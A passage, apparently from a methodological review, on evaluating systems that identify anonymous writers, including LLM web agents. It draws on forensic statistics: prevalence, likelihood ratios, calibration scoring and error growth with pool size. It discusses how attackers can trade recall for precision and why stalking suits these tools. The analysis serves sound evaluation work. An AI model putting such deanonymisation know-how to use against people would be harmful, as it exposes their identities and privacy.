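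When every query had a match, the two versions of the system tested this way had recalls of about 38% and 48% at 90% precision. As matches became rarer, the threshold had to rise to keep precision at 90%, so recall fell, but the decline levelled off. The paper reports a recall of at least 9% even at a prevalence of 0.01%, or one person in ten thousand. In a million accounts with that prevalence, a hundred people would have a match. At 9% recall, the system would name nine of them correctly and give about one wrong name.

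Low prevalence does not make identification impossible, because an attacker who can adjust the threshold can trade recall for precision. Somebody searching a million accounts may not mind missing most of the people who could be found. In website fingerprinting, for example, the best previous attack had a precision of 1.4% when there were a thousand ordinary page visits for every sensitive one. Wang raised this to 78% by making classifiers reject their less certain matches, while requiring that they still recognise at least a fifth of the sensitive visits.

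However, the result at one in ten thousand is hard to establish with a sample of 5,000 people, because at 9% recall, a precision of 90% allows a false-identification rate of only about one in a million. The result is also hard to reconcile with another finding in the paper. The simplest version of the system uses the similarity between two profiles as its confidence score. When the researchers ranked all 10,000 queries by their highest similarity score, the ranking was barely better than random at separating people with a match from people without one. Both findings can hold only if a few very high scores belong almost entirely to people with a match, while the remaining scores are nearly useless for predicting whether a match exists.

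The reply also doesn't show that the 90% figure from the Hacker News test would hold when most people have no match. The researchers point out that their web agent gives only one combination of precision and recall, so one can't be traded for the other. The experiment with unmatched queries used a different system, a fixed pool, and Reddit users with long histories. It shows that some systems can stay precise when matches are rare, but not that the web agent would.

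An independent test that included people without a match had weaker results. Some services pass a user's messages to a chatbot without revealing who sent them. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether the chatbot's provider could still recognise its customers by comparing the anonymous conversations with earlier ones. They set the threshold so that the system falsely identified 10% of the users with no earlier conversations on file as known users. At that setting, it correctly matched at least one conversation for up to about 10% of the known users of general chatbots. For coding assistants, the figure was 50% to 75%, but that group had only about 30 known users.

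When recall and the false-identification rate are both 10%, precision can't be higher than the prevalence. If one user in ten had earlier conversations on file, at most one in ten of the system's identifications of chatbot users would be correct. For the coding assistants, the maximum would be between 36% and 45%. These figures count users, not conversations, and they leave out cases where the system confused one known user with another, which would lower precision further. The system was still far better than guessing, and a stricter threshold might well have made it more precise. A test limited to known users could not have shown any of this.

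### What the prevalence is in real use

An attacker doesn't choose π in the way a tester does, but some attackers start from a much better position than others.

Prevalence may be high when an investigator has a short list of suspects. Suppose a company wants to know which of twelve employees wrote an anonymous post about an internal document. For a single post, the prevalence π is the probability that the writer is on the list. If only those twelve people could have seen the document, π is close to 100%, and closed-world precision is a reasonable guide. If somebody might have forwarded the document, π could be nearer 50%. As an illustration, with the Hacker News agent's recall and wrong-person rate, a prevalence of 50% would lower precision from 90% to 82% if the false-identification rate was 0.074, or to 69% if it was 0.225. That loss is tolerable for research, but perhaps not for an employee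 who is wrongly named. The greater risk is that the writer isn't on the list at all, in which case the prevalence is zero and every name the system gives is wrong.

A stalker usually searches in the other direction, from a known person to an unknown account. Here the query is the named person, and π is the probability that this person has an account in the pool. Lermen and colleagues designed their LinkedIn experiment with this threat in mind, and gave each of the 987 people an account to find. The design fits a stalker who has heard the target mention posting on a particular forum. It fits less well if the stalker only suspects that an account exists, or doesn't know which site it is on. The system may then attribute a stranger's posts to the target. The intruders who searched Google's anonymised data had the same problem.

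This makes stalking one of the most worrying uses, because closed-world results are closest to accurate for it. Closed-world tests assume that the target has a match, and the stalker already knows that this is true.

A sweep of a whole platform is very different. Lermen writes in a summary of the paper that with enough computing power these methods "would already scale to entire platforms". If a government or company tried to name the owner of every account, π would be the share of owners whose identity the system could find in public material or a database. Nobody seems to have measured this share for any large platform. It is probably much higher on a forum for software engineers, many of whom have a professional page, than in a support group for people with an illness. Searching a population for members of a small group raises a similar problem, where the base rate is the group's share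 of the population.

If an operator ran the Hacker News agent on a million accounts and 1% of them had a findable owner, the agent's rates would give about 6,700 correct names and, with a false-identification rate of 0.074, about 74,000 wrong ones. A closed-world precision of 90% could therefore mislead most in a sweep like this, which is also where an operator would gain most from a strict threshold.

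An operator can also raise the prevalence by choosing queries. Li did this by selecting only interviews that mentioned a published work. Someone searching a forum could similarly skip every account that never mentions a job or a city. The remaining accounts would be more likely to have a match, and the figures for them would not apply to the whole forum.

Changing the pool also changes the prevalence. Adding named people to a database makes it more likely that a given writer is in it, but it also adds people whom the system could confuse with that writer. Researchers can easily mistake one effect for the other. Wang found that earlier researchers studying website fingerprinting had attributed a fall in performance to the larger number of web pages in their tests, but they had also made the sensitive pages a smaller share of the visits.

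## Likelihood ratios and stated confidence

Forensic scientists have long had to work without knowing the prevalence. Before they compare a crime-scene fingerprint with a suspect's, they seldom know how likely the suspect is to have left it. Many therefore report only how strongly the print points to the suspect and let the court decide how likely it is that the suspect left it. A tester can treat a name from an AI system the same way, by first measuring the strength of the evidence and then accounting for the prevalence.

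### What a match is worth

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Suppose the blood at a crime scene has the same type as the suspect's, and 10% of people have that type. A match was certain if the suspect left the blood and had a 10% chance if somebody else did, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.1, or 10. A ratio above one supports the first hypothesis, a ratio below one supports its rival, and a ratio of exactly one supports neither.

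How far the match should convince anybody depends on what they knew before. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the other evidence gives the suspect a 20% chance of being the source, the prior odds are 1 to 4. The match multiplies those odds by 10, giving 10 to 4, or a probability of 71%. If the suspect is instead one of a thousand men who could equally well have left the blood, the prior odds are 1 to 999, and the same match raises the probability to only 1%. In an identification test, the prior odds that a query has a match are π / (1 − π).

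Evett, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Finding the way forward for forensic science in the US*, explain why a forensic scientist should report only the likelihood ratio. The scientist's expertise covers the probability of the observations under each side's account of events. The probability that an account is true also depends on the alibi, the witnesses and everything else the jury hears. To say that the suspect probably left the blood, the scientist would have to assess all of that evidence too, and a juror who then considered the alibi would count it twice.

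The ratio still depends on some facts of the case, because these determine who else might be the source. Evett and colleagues give the example of an eyewitness who describes the offender's ethnic appearance. Genetic variants differ in frequency between ethnic groups, so the description changes how rare a matching DNA profile is among the possible offenders. Similarly, a post about marathon training rules out a much larger share of candidates if the writer could be anybody than if the writer must belong to a running forum.

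### The prosecutor's fallacy

People easily confuse the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a matching person is innocent. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, named this mistake the *prosecutor's fallacy* after an experienced prosecutor made it in conversation with one of them. The prosecutor reasoned that if 10% of people have the blood type, a matching defendant has a 10% chance of being innocent and so a 90% chance of being guilty. This ignores the prior odds. If the prior probability of guilt is 20%, a match raises it to the 71% calculated above.

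They illustrate the error with briefcases. Suppose every lawyer owns a briefcase, and so does one in ten people in the general population. By the prosecutor's logic, a man with a briefcase has a 90% chance of being a lawyer. But if a crowd of 1,000 people includes five lawyers, about 100 people own briefcases, and only 5% of those are lawyers.

The same mistake is easy to make with identification results. In the invented test of 100 forum profiles, the system named somebody for 8% of the writers who had no match. If one writer in ten has a match, a name the system gives has a 44% chance of being right, not the 92% a reader might infer from that 8%.

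Thompson and Schumann tested how wording affects the mistake. They gave 144 students a description of a robbery in which a hair from the robber's ski mask was indistinguishable from the suspect's. Half the students read that there was only a 2% chance of such a match if the suspect was innocent. The other half read that 2% of people have such hair, which would be about 20,000 people in a city of a million. In the first group, 16 of 72 students put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%, the answer that the fallacy produces, compared with three of 72 in the second.

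The second wording encouraged the opposite mistake. Twelve students in that group, compared with six in the other, didn't change their estimate after reading about the hair. Thompson and Schumann call this the *defense attorney's fallacy*, the belief that a match proves nothing because thousands of people would match. It overlooks that almost none of those people are suspects. Most students made neither error in its pure form, and on the whole they gave the statistics less weight than Bayes' rule requires.

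Experts also misstate likelihood ratios. Evett and colleagues quote a guide to DNA statistics for American defence lawyers, which describes a mixed sample as 4.73 quadrillion times more likely to have come from the suspect and the victim than from the victim and an unknown person. Correctly stated, the DNA profile is that many times more probable if the sources were the suspect and the victim than if they were the victim and an unknown person. The incorrect version gives the odds that the suspect was a source, which nobody can know from the DNA alone.

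### A likelihood ratio for a name

In 2016 PCAST, a council of scientists that advised the US president, published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a review of methods such as fingerprint and bullet comparison. The council calculates a likelihood ratio from tests of examiners by dividing the rate at which they declare a match when two samples have the same source by the rate when the sources differ.

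For a system that searches a pool, the equivalent is recall divided by the false-identification rate. This ratio compares the explanation that the named person is the source with the explanation that the source is not in the pool. In the invented test it is 60% divided by 8%, or 7.5. With a prevalence of 75%, the prior odds are 3 to 1, so the posterior odds are 22.5 to 1. This matches the counts of 45 right names and two names for people without a match.

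This simple ratio leaves out the three wrong names the system gave for people who did have a match. Including them lowers the odds that a name was right from 22.5:1 to 9:1. The omission matters less at low prevalence, when most wrong names come from queries without a match. Someone who denies writing a post is claiming that another person wrote it, and that person may be inside or outside the pool. No single ratio covers this denial, because the mix of the two possibilities changes with prevalence. The false-identification rate also depends on the size of the pool, so the ratio from one pool does not carry over to a larger one.

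The ratio is also an average over every name the system gave, so a name based on a rare job, a small town and an unusual hobby gets the same 7.5 as one based on a common job in a large city.

Small samples add further uncertainty. PCAST recommends reporting the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate. Two false identifications in 25 queries are compatible with a true rate of up to 23%, which would cut the likelihood ratio from 7.5 to 2.6. Even with no false identifications in 25 queries, the true rate might be as high as about 11%. Dividing recall by the observed rate of zero would give an infinite ratio, but the upper bound supports a ratio of only about 5.

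One of PCAST's conventions does not suit identification systems. The council wants false positive rates given to juries to exclude inconclusive examinations, so that an examiner can't hide ten wrong matches among 990 inconclusive results. An identification system usually has no separate answer for "this person is not in the pool", so it can only abstain. If a tester excluded abstentions, only wrong names would remain for people outside the pool, and the false-identification rate would be 100% by definition.

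A closed-world test supplies the numerator of this ratio but not the denominator. The Hacker News agent had a recall of 67%. Under the nonzero false-identification rates assumed in the earlier table, from 0.074 to 0.743, its likelihood ratio would range from 9 to 0.9. At 0.9, the agent would be slightly more likely to name somebody for a person it couldn't find than to correctly identify a person it could.

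This gap has been large in firearms examination. In several studies, examiners matched bullets or cartridge cases to guns in a set that always included the right one. In an addendum to its report, PCAST (2017) concluded that such studies had underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by more than a hundredfold. Underestimating the false positive rate a hundredfold would make a likelihood ratio a hundred times too large. The error may be smaller for identification agents, because the examiners could use relations between the samples in a set, for instance by elimination, while an agent searching the web has no such list to work through.

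### Revising a stated confidence

A stated confidence is a posterior probability, so it incorporates prior odds, whether or not the system's developer chose them. A well-calibrated system is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence, but it is calibrated only for the mix of queries it was tested on.

Suppose a system is calibrated on a test in which half the queries have a match. The prior odds are even, so 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If somebody then uses the system where one query in a thousand has a match, the prior odds are 1 to 999 and the posterior odds are 9 to 999. A name the system returns with a displayed confidence of 90% would have a 0.9% chance of being right.

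The table gives the corrected probability for three levels of confidence, all calibrated where half the queries have a match.

| Stated confidence | Likelihood ratio | If 50% have a match | If 10% do | If 1% do | If 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 90% | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 99 | 99% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

To be 90% sure of a name at a prevalence of 0.1%, an investigator would need a likelihood ratio of about 9,000.

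The correction assumes that all the wrong names in the original test came from queries with no match in the pool. If half of them came from mistaking one person in the pool for another, the 0.9% would become 1.8%. Testers therefore have to record the two kinds of error separately at each level of confidence.

### Confidence labels from language models

Wen and Li had language models attach a verbal confidence label to each name the models proposed for a synthetic interview, then checked how often the names with each label were correct. Across six configurations of five models, keeping only the names marked "High" or "Very High" raised precision from between 18% and 45% to between 89% and 97%. An attacker could apply this filter without extra effort. The filter also discards some correct names, and it kept between 17% and 92% of them, depending on the model.

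The precision of the same confidence label varied between models. For the six configurations, the gap in precision between "High" and "Very High" was 7 to 22 percentage points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 53 points, with "High" right 44% of the time and "Very High" 97%. An operator who had learned to act on every "High" from one of the six configurations would be wrong more often than right after switching to Gemini.

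Changing how much a model reasons can also change how reliable its confidence labels are. More reasoning raised the precision of GPT-5 Mini's high-confidence names from 44% to 69%, while GPT-5.6 Terra gave more high-confidence names at about the same precision, 94%. A threshold chosen for one model at one setting therefore needs rechecking whenever either changes.

Nobody can convert these percentages into likelihood ratios or adjust them for a lower prevalence, because the test was closed-world and doesn't show how often Gemini would give the label "Very High" for somebody it could not possibly find. If it often did, the label would be weak evidence despite the 97% figure. Wen and Li warn against reading their figures as estimates of risk for the population.

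### Scoring calibration

If a system reports likelihood ratios as numbers, a tester can score them with the *log-likelihood-ratio cost*, or Cllr. Researchers developed it for software that recognises speakers by voice. For a system that compares pairs of profiles, the formula is:

> Cllr = ½ × (average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over pairs by the same writer + average of log₂(1 + LR) over pairs by different writers)

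LR is the ratio that the system reported for a pair. A perfect system, with enormous ratios for pairs by the same writer and tiny ones for pairs by different writers, scores 0. A system that always reports a ratio of 1, which favours neither answer, scores 1. The penalty grows as the ratio favours the wrong answer more strongly, from 1.6 for a ratio of 2 to 6.7 for a ratio of 100.

Suppose a system compares ten pairs of profiles by the same writer and ten by different writers, and reports only two values:

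| | Reports 100 | Reports 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same writer | 8 pairs | 2 pairs |
| Different writers | 2 pairs | 8 pairs |

The system is right about 16 of the 20 pairs. The penalty is 0.014 for each right answer and 6.66 for each wrong one. The average penalty in each row is (8 × 0.014 + 2 × 6.66) / 10, or 1.34, so Cllr is also 1.34. A user who took these ratios at face value would be worse off than one with no system.

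The system overstates the strength of its evidence. It reported a likelihood ratio of 100 for 80% of the same-writer pairs and 20% of the different-writer pairs, so the ratio should have been 80/20, or 4. Its 1/100 should likewise have been 1/4. With the corrected values, Cllr falls to 0.72. This is the *discrimination* error, which remains because the system can't always tell the two kinds of pair apart. The 0.62 removed by the correction is the *calibration* error. In a real test, an algorithm finds the corrected values from the known answers, keeping the order of the system's scores. A developer may be able to remove calibration error by rescaling the scores, but reducing discrimination error takes a better system.

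A good Cllr is hard to define. Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, reviewed 136 publications on automated systems to look for typical values. Eighty reported a Cllr, and 45 of those also split it into discrimination and calibration losses. Values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98 for speaker recognition and from 0.12 to 1.66 for face comparison. The reviewers suspect that the choice of dataset may have affected the values more than the method did, and they recommend comparing systems on shared public data.

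Cllr also gives equal weight to the two kinds of pair, as if the prior odds were even, so it is a poor guide to a search in which almost nobody has a match. A perfectly calibrated system whose ratios never exceed 100 might score well, yet at a prevalence of 0.1%, no name it gives could have more than about a 9% chance of being right. Van Lierop and colleagues mention a plot of *empirical cross-entropy*, which extends the score to other prior odds.

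### Error rates or likelihood ratios?

Forensic scientists disagree about whether a court should hear an expert's error rates or a likelihood ratio for the evidence in the case. PCAST argued for error rates. It wanted examiners who rely on judgement to take tests with known answers, and courts to hear how often such examiners were wrong. It found two well-designed studies of fingerprint examination. The false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 in one and 1 in 18 in the other. People who imagined themselves as jurors in an online experiment had estimated the rate at about 1 in 5.5 million.

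The council set out Bayes' rule in an appendix, but worried that people would disagree about the prior odds and that many jurors would not understand how these odds affect the result. It noted that some commentators would rather give jurors the measured rates and let them reason for themselves. For example, a juror might hear that a test wrongly declares a match once in a hundred times, remember that two witnesses saw the defendant 1,000 miles away, and conclude that the match was probably wrong.

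Evett and colleagues objected that this approach still has the examiner declare that two samples share a source and then tell the court the declaration might be wrong. They want the examiner to give the weight of the evidence instead, as a likelihood ratio. In their view a weight can mislead but can't be simply right or wrong, just as rain doesn't refute a forecaster who gave an 80% chance of sun. They would test examiners on pairs with known sources too, but would look for large ratios when the sources are the same and small ones when they differ.

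The positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Dividing PCAST's two rates gives a likelihood ratio, but only for an examiner declaring a match, so a clear print and a smudged one get the same weight. A ratio for the particular print uses more of the evidence, but unless someone checks that such ratios are calibrated, they can mislead as badly as the system that reported 100 when it should have reported 4.

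A deeper disagreement concerns judgement. Evett and colleagues think informed judgement has to remain central because no database ever fits a case exactly. Morrison, who also favours likelihood ratios, argued in 2022 for replacing judgement with statistical models tested under the conditions of real cases. In an addendum answering critics who thought experience could establish that a method works, PCAST wrote that none of them had identified an alternative to testing. It pointed to an FBI study in which DNA analysis showed that 11% of hairs that examiners had found indistinguishable under the microscope came from different people.

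The 11% that PCAST called an error rate is the share of declared matches that were wrong, or one minus precision. It therefore depends on how often the FBI's suspects were the source of the hairs. If investigators usually had good reason to suspect them, a much larger share of the same examiners' declared matches would be wrong when comparing hairs from people chosen at random.

PCAST's argument about testing is the more convincing one for AI systems. A model's stated confidence is also a judgement, and in Wen and Li's results its reliability varied with the model and the reasoning setting. A tester needs to measure at least recall and the false-identification rate at a fixed threshold. A separate likelihood ratio for each name would be more informative, provided the tester has also measured its calibration.

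The National District Attorneys Association (2016), the largest organisation of US prosecutors, wrote to the president objecting to the logic of PCAST's report. Some advocates for defendants oppose likelihood ratios, particularly those from software that interprets mixed DNA samples. They say that comparing the prosecution's hypothesis with a laboratory's version of the defence takes over the jury's role and conflicts with the presumption of innocence. Sallavaci, in *Algorithms on Trial*, replies that these critics misunderstand both the expert's role and the presumption. The reply is convincing as long as the expert does not assign prior odds. But restating a ratio as the odds of guilt, as in the guide for defence lawyers, does take over the jury's role and conflict with the presumption.

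### Verbal scales and current standards

Many laboratories translate likelihood ratios into phrases. A scale might use "moderate support" for any ratio from 10 to 100, for example. Such a phrase has a numerical definition, unlike a language model's "High", but it can still cover a wide range of probabilities. At a prevalence of 10%, a name is 53% likely to be right if the ratio is 10 and 92% likely if the ratio is 100. Readers can also easily mistake a phrase about support for a statement about probability. Most people would call a ratio of 1,000 strong, but at a prevalence of 0.1% it raises the odds that the name is right only to about even.

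The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) has adopted the principles that Evett and colleagues defend, and its guideline on evaluative reporting centres on the likelihood ratio. In June 2025 ISO, the international standards body, published ISO 21043-4, the interpretation part of its forensic science standard. It covers likelihood ratios and allows experts to express them in numbers or words. The standard's requirements apply to every forensic discipline, whether the opinion comes from a person's judgement or a statistical model.

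Dozens of forensic scientists and statisticians criticised the European accreditation body's 2025 document on expert opinions. After a meeting, the body removed the document's two forensic examples and referred readers to the ISO 21043 standard instead (Morrison, Biedermann and colleagues, 2026).

Biedermann signed that letter but also criticises the standard. ISO 21043-4 still permits *categorical opinions*, in which an expert states that a trace came from a particular person. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026) object that this permission rests on the practitioner's judgement of what would be impossible, and argue that it brings back the unwarranted certainty that probabilistic reporting was supposed to remove. The UK's Forensic Science Regulator also lists categorical interpretation as one of four kinds, alongside investigative, evaluative and analytical.

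A categorical opinion implies an infinite likelihood ratio. In the more favourable of PCAST's two fingerprint studies, the upper limit on the rate of wrongly declared matches was one in 306 comparisons. At that rate, an average declared match has a likelihood ratio of at most 306. If the prior odds that a suspect is the source are 1 to 999, the match raises the probability to at most 23%.

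## How the number of candidates changes the result

The fingerprint error rate of up to one in 306 comes from tests in which an examiner compares two prints. A search repeats that comparison for every candidate in the pool. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives this as the reason searching a database of faces is harder than comparing two photographs. If the person isn't in the database, the algorithm has to give every face in it a low score, because one high score is enough for a false identification.

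### Coincidental matches

A *coincidental match* is a match to a person who is not the source but shares the features compared. Suppose a comparison with the wrong person produces one with probability p. It then fails to produce one with probability 1 − p. If N comparisons are independent, the probability that all of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, which leaves

> chance of at least one coincidental match = 1 − (1 − p)^N

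The table shows the result for a p of one in a million.

| Pool size N | Expected number of coincidental matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If the writer isn't in the pool and the system names somebody whenever it finds a match, the last column is its false-identification rate. The rate grows almost in proportion to the pool's size at first, then levels off because it can't exceed 100%. The number of people who match keeps growing.

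The comparisons in a real search are not independent, because they all use the same query. Suppose 99 queries out of 100 are so distinctive that no stranger matches them, and the last is so vague that one stranger in 10,000 does. The average p is still one in a million. In a pool of a million people, the formula predicts at least one false match for about 63 of the 100 queries. Only the vague query would actually have any, and it would have about a hundred. The expected total number of false matches is the same either way. A tester who puts an average p into the formula will overestimate how many queries produce false matches and underestimate how many people a vague query can falsely match.

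Candidates also resemble one another. Identical twins share their DNA, and colleagues on one project share an employer, a town and a subject, so evidence that matches one of them may well match several. The value of p therefore depends on who is in the pool as well as on the system. In one NIST example, a face recognition algorithm had a false-identification rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women. The database held only 3.4 times as many women born in East Asia (94,115) as in Eastern Europe (27,994), so most of the gap must come from the algorithm being worse at telling the East Asian women apart. NIST warns that these rates do not carry over to databases with a different mix of people.

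Some searches also involve far more comparisons than anyone reports. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann, 2024) gives the example of an examiner who tries to match a cut wire to a cutting tool. The examiner makes a test cut with the tool and slides the wire along it, looking for the place where the scratches line up. For a blade 15 millimetres long with two cutting edges and a wire 2 millimetres thick, this takes at least 15 separate comparisons. Moving the wire one pixel of a microscope image at a time takes about 40,000, but neighbouring positions overlap almost completely, so these comparisons are far from independent.

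No study had measured error rates for wires, so the researchers pooled three studies of similar marks and estimated a false match rate of 2% per comparison. At that rate, 15 independent comparisons have a 26% chance of producing at least one false match. The chance for the whole examination is probably higher, since 15 is the minimum number of comparisons, but nobody can calculate it from the 40,000 positions because they overlap and so aren't independent. When searching a database of 1,000 items, the error rate per comparison would have to be about one in 10,000 to keep the chance of a false match below 10%.

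An AI agent that searches the web makes hidden comparisons too. It may read only two pages closely before naming someone, but the search engine has already picked those pages from a vast number of others. The effective candidate pool is everyone the search engine could have returned, and the agent's transcript does not show how many people that is.

### Near matches

The formula treats a match as either happening or not, but most identification systems rank candidates by resemblance, and a larger pool can change who ranks first. A *near match* is a wrong candidate who closely resembles the source.

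Suppose a query contains ten details about the writer, and any given stranger has an independent 10% chance of sharing each one. A system names the best candidate if that person shares at least seven details. In a pool of 10,000 strangers, its false-identification rate would be 9%. In a pool of a million, about nine strangers would share seven or more details, so the rate would be practically 100%. Requiring eight details would lower the rate in the larger pool to 31%, and requiring nine would lower it to below 1%. But few people mention the same nine things about themselves in two places, so the system would then miss most of the true matches.

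Near matches also make the system's answer harder to check. The search chose the candidate because it resembles the source, so a strong resemblance is weaker evidence than it would be for a suspect the police found some other way. Two studies of fingerprint examiners found very different results on how much this can matter.

*Fingerprint error rate on close non-matches* (Koehler and Liu, 2020) analysed a mandatory proficiency test taken by 125 fingerprint agencies. Two of the fingerprint pairs in the test came from different people but had many features in common. On one pair, 17 of 107 answers (15.9%) were false matches. On the other, 27 of 96 (28.1%) were.

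Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, tested 156 examiners on prints returned by a search of the FBI's fingerprint database. The researchers were worried that this database would lead to more false matches because it is larger and better at finding similar prints than its predecessor. Each examiner was assigned 80 pairs from different people and 20 from the same person. The examiners did not know these proportions, according to To and Cuellar (2026) in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*. Of the 11,394 responses to pairs from different people, 0.2% were false matches. One examiner made most of these errors, and no two examiners made the same one. The researchers found no evidence that the false match rate had risen.

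A declared match is much weaker evidence when the false match rate is 28.1% than when it is 0.2%. Examiners in the FBI study correctly matched 62.6% of the pairs from the same person, so a declared match had a likelihood ratio of about 300. For a pair like the harder one in the proficiency test, the ratio could not exceed 3.6 even if examiners recognised every true match.

Both results can be right. The proficiency test used two exceptionally difficult pairs, while the FBI study averaged over 151 pairs, some of which were probably easy to tell apart. Examiners in the FBI study could also decline to decide, and they called 30% of the pairs from different people inconclusive or unusable. Hicklin and colleagues suggest that precautions at some agencies may be working. The study is therefore good evidence that trained people can cope with the near matches that a very large search usually returns.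 It is weaker evidence about the rare search that returns an almost perfect lookalike, which is the one most likely to put the wrong person in court.

A language model that checks the top candidates from a search does the same job as the examiner. Its error rate on randomly chosen wrong candidates would poorly predict its performance, because a search rarely returns random candidates. Testers need to measure the error rate on wrong candidates returned by a search of a realistically large pool.

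### What face recognition achieves at 12 million

The number of candidates can matter little when the evidence is distinctive enough, as in face recognition. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), who leads NIST's tests, describes adding his 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people and searching it with ten algorithms. Searches using photographs taken up to 17 years later, in shadow or even in full profile, still returned the portrait in first place with a high score.

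According to Grother's summary, a face search with a leading recent algorithm always succeeds if the person is in the database, the photograph is of reasonable quality and not manipulated, and the stored picture is not too old. The remaining high scores for wrong people come mainly from twins, siblings and records that list one person under two names. Raising the threshold doesn't help much with identical twins. Twins and other multiples made up about 3% of US births in 2022.

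*NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (ID Tech Wire, 2024) reports that an NEC algorithm missed 0.15% of the people in the database, at a false-identification rate of 0.1%. The article restates this as identifying individuals correctly 99.85% of the time. But if the algorithm were used at this setting on a crowd in which one person in a thousand was in the database, about half of the names it gave would be wrong.

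### Projecting to pools nobody has tested

Researchers can rarely test a text-based system on millions of candidates, so they measure how performance falls as a small pool grows and extrapolate to larger pools.

Lermen and colleagues did this with their LinkedIn experiment. They drew smaller pools at random from the 89,000 Hacker News accounts, always keeping the right account in, and measured recall at 90% precision. It fell from 90% with ten candidates to 55.2% with all 89,000. They then fitted a straight line to recall against the logarithm of the pool size:

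> recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

Every tenfold increase in the pool lowers the result by about nine percentage points. The projected result is 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. The result for a simpler version of the system that used only similarity scores fell faster and would reach zero before ten million. The researchers made a similar projection for the Reddit test over time, using pools of up to 10,000, and got about 35% for a million candidates. They call this projection coarse and advise reading it with large margins of error.

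The 27% is not a forecast for the internet. Every query had a match in every pool, so the line does not cover false identifications of people outside the pool. The researchers also held precision at 90% by using the known answers to choose a new confidence threshold for each pool, and an attacker with 100 million candidates would not have those answers.

The system's design is another reason for caution. It ranks the whole pool by similarity, then passes the top 100 candidates to a language model, which picks one. The right account makes this shortlist only if fewer than 100 strangers look more similar, which is about one in 900 in a pool of 89,000 and one in a million in a pool of 100 million. The experiment couldn't measure how many people are distinctive enough for the larger pool, because it didn't include a million strangers. An attacker could lengthen the shortlist, but this would cost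 more and give the language model more near matches to reject.

A straight line is also only one possible curve. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, derived a curve from a model of how people come to look alike. They start with the simplest search, in which each person has a fixed description, such as a birth date, sex and postal code. People with identical descriptions form a group, and the system can only guess among them. If four people share a description, each has a one in four chance of being identified, so on average the system identifies one person per group correctly. The share of people it identifies correctly, written κ, is therefore the number of groups divided by N.

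To predict how the number of groups grows, they use a *Pitman–Yor process*, a standard statistical model for dividing a population into groups of very unequal size. People join one at a time. Each either joins an existing group, with a probability that rises with the group's size, or starts a new one. Two parameters, d and α, control how often new groups appear. The expected share of correct identifications is then

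> κ(N) = [Γ(1 + α) × Γ(N + d + α) / (Γ(d + α) × Γ(N + α)) − α] / (N × d)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The paper converts d and α into two quantities that are easier to interpret. One is the entropy, the average amount of information in a description. The other is the *tail complexity*, which measures how much of the population has rare descriptions. With a high tail complexity, there are always more unusual people to find, and κ falls slowly. With a low one, κ stays high for a while and then collapses.

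The derivation assumes that the people in the pool are independent draws from one population and that their descriptions never change, but faces and posting histories do change. Rocher and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee for such cases and tested the formula on 476 measured curves instead. Most of these came from exact matching on census records, surveys, browser settings and simulated data. Another 18 came from records such as shopping baskets and installed apps, and 58 came from machine learning systems that recognise people by their faces, movements, phone contacts or writing.

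Rocher and colleagues fitted the formula to the small-pool end of each curve and predicted the result for the full pool. When the full pool was ten times the size of the largest pool used for fitting, the typical error was 5 percentage points for exact matching and 10 for the machine learning systems. The next best method after the straight line was a quadratic in the logarithm of N, specified in their supplement, which had a typical error of 26 points for the machine learning systems.

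In the paper's example, a method identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000. The formula predicts 21% in a pool of 10,000, while a straight line through the same two points, with pool size on a logarithmic scale, gives 61%.

The measurements by Lermen and colleagues suggest that their straight line is, if anything, too pessimistic. The formula describes a system that always guesses, so strictly it doesn't apply to recall at a fixed precision, but its curve fits their six measurements about as well as the line does. With α = 0 and d = 0.945, the curve misses by at most 2.7 points, compared with 3.4 for the line.

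| Pool size | Measured recall | Straight line | Pitman–Yor curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 89% | 90% |
| 100 | 82% | 81% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 72% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 63% | 62% |
| 30,000 | 59% | 59% | 58% |
| 89,000 | 55% | 54% | 55% |
| 1 million | not measured | 45% | 48% |
| 100 million | not measured | 27% | 37% |

The two curves are within two points of each other over the measured range of 10 to 89,000 candidates, so we can't tell from the data which is right. At 100 million candidates, they are ten points apart.

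The formula has also performed poorly when extrapolating this far. Going from 89,000 to 100 million candidates means predicting from less than 0.1% of the full pool. When Rocher and colleagues predicted from 0.1%, the typical error for machine learning systems was 23 points. Picking a number at random between zero and the last measured value was only slightly worse, with a typical error of 29 points.

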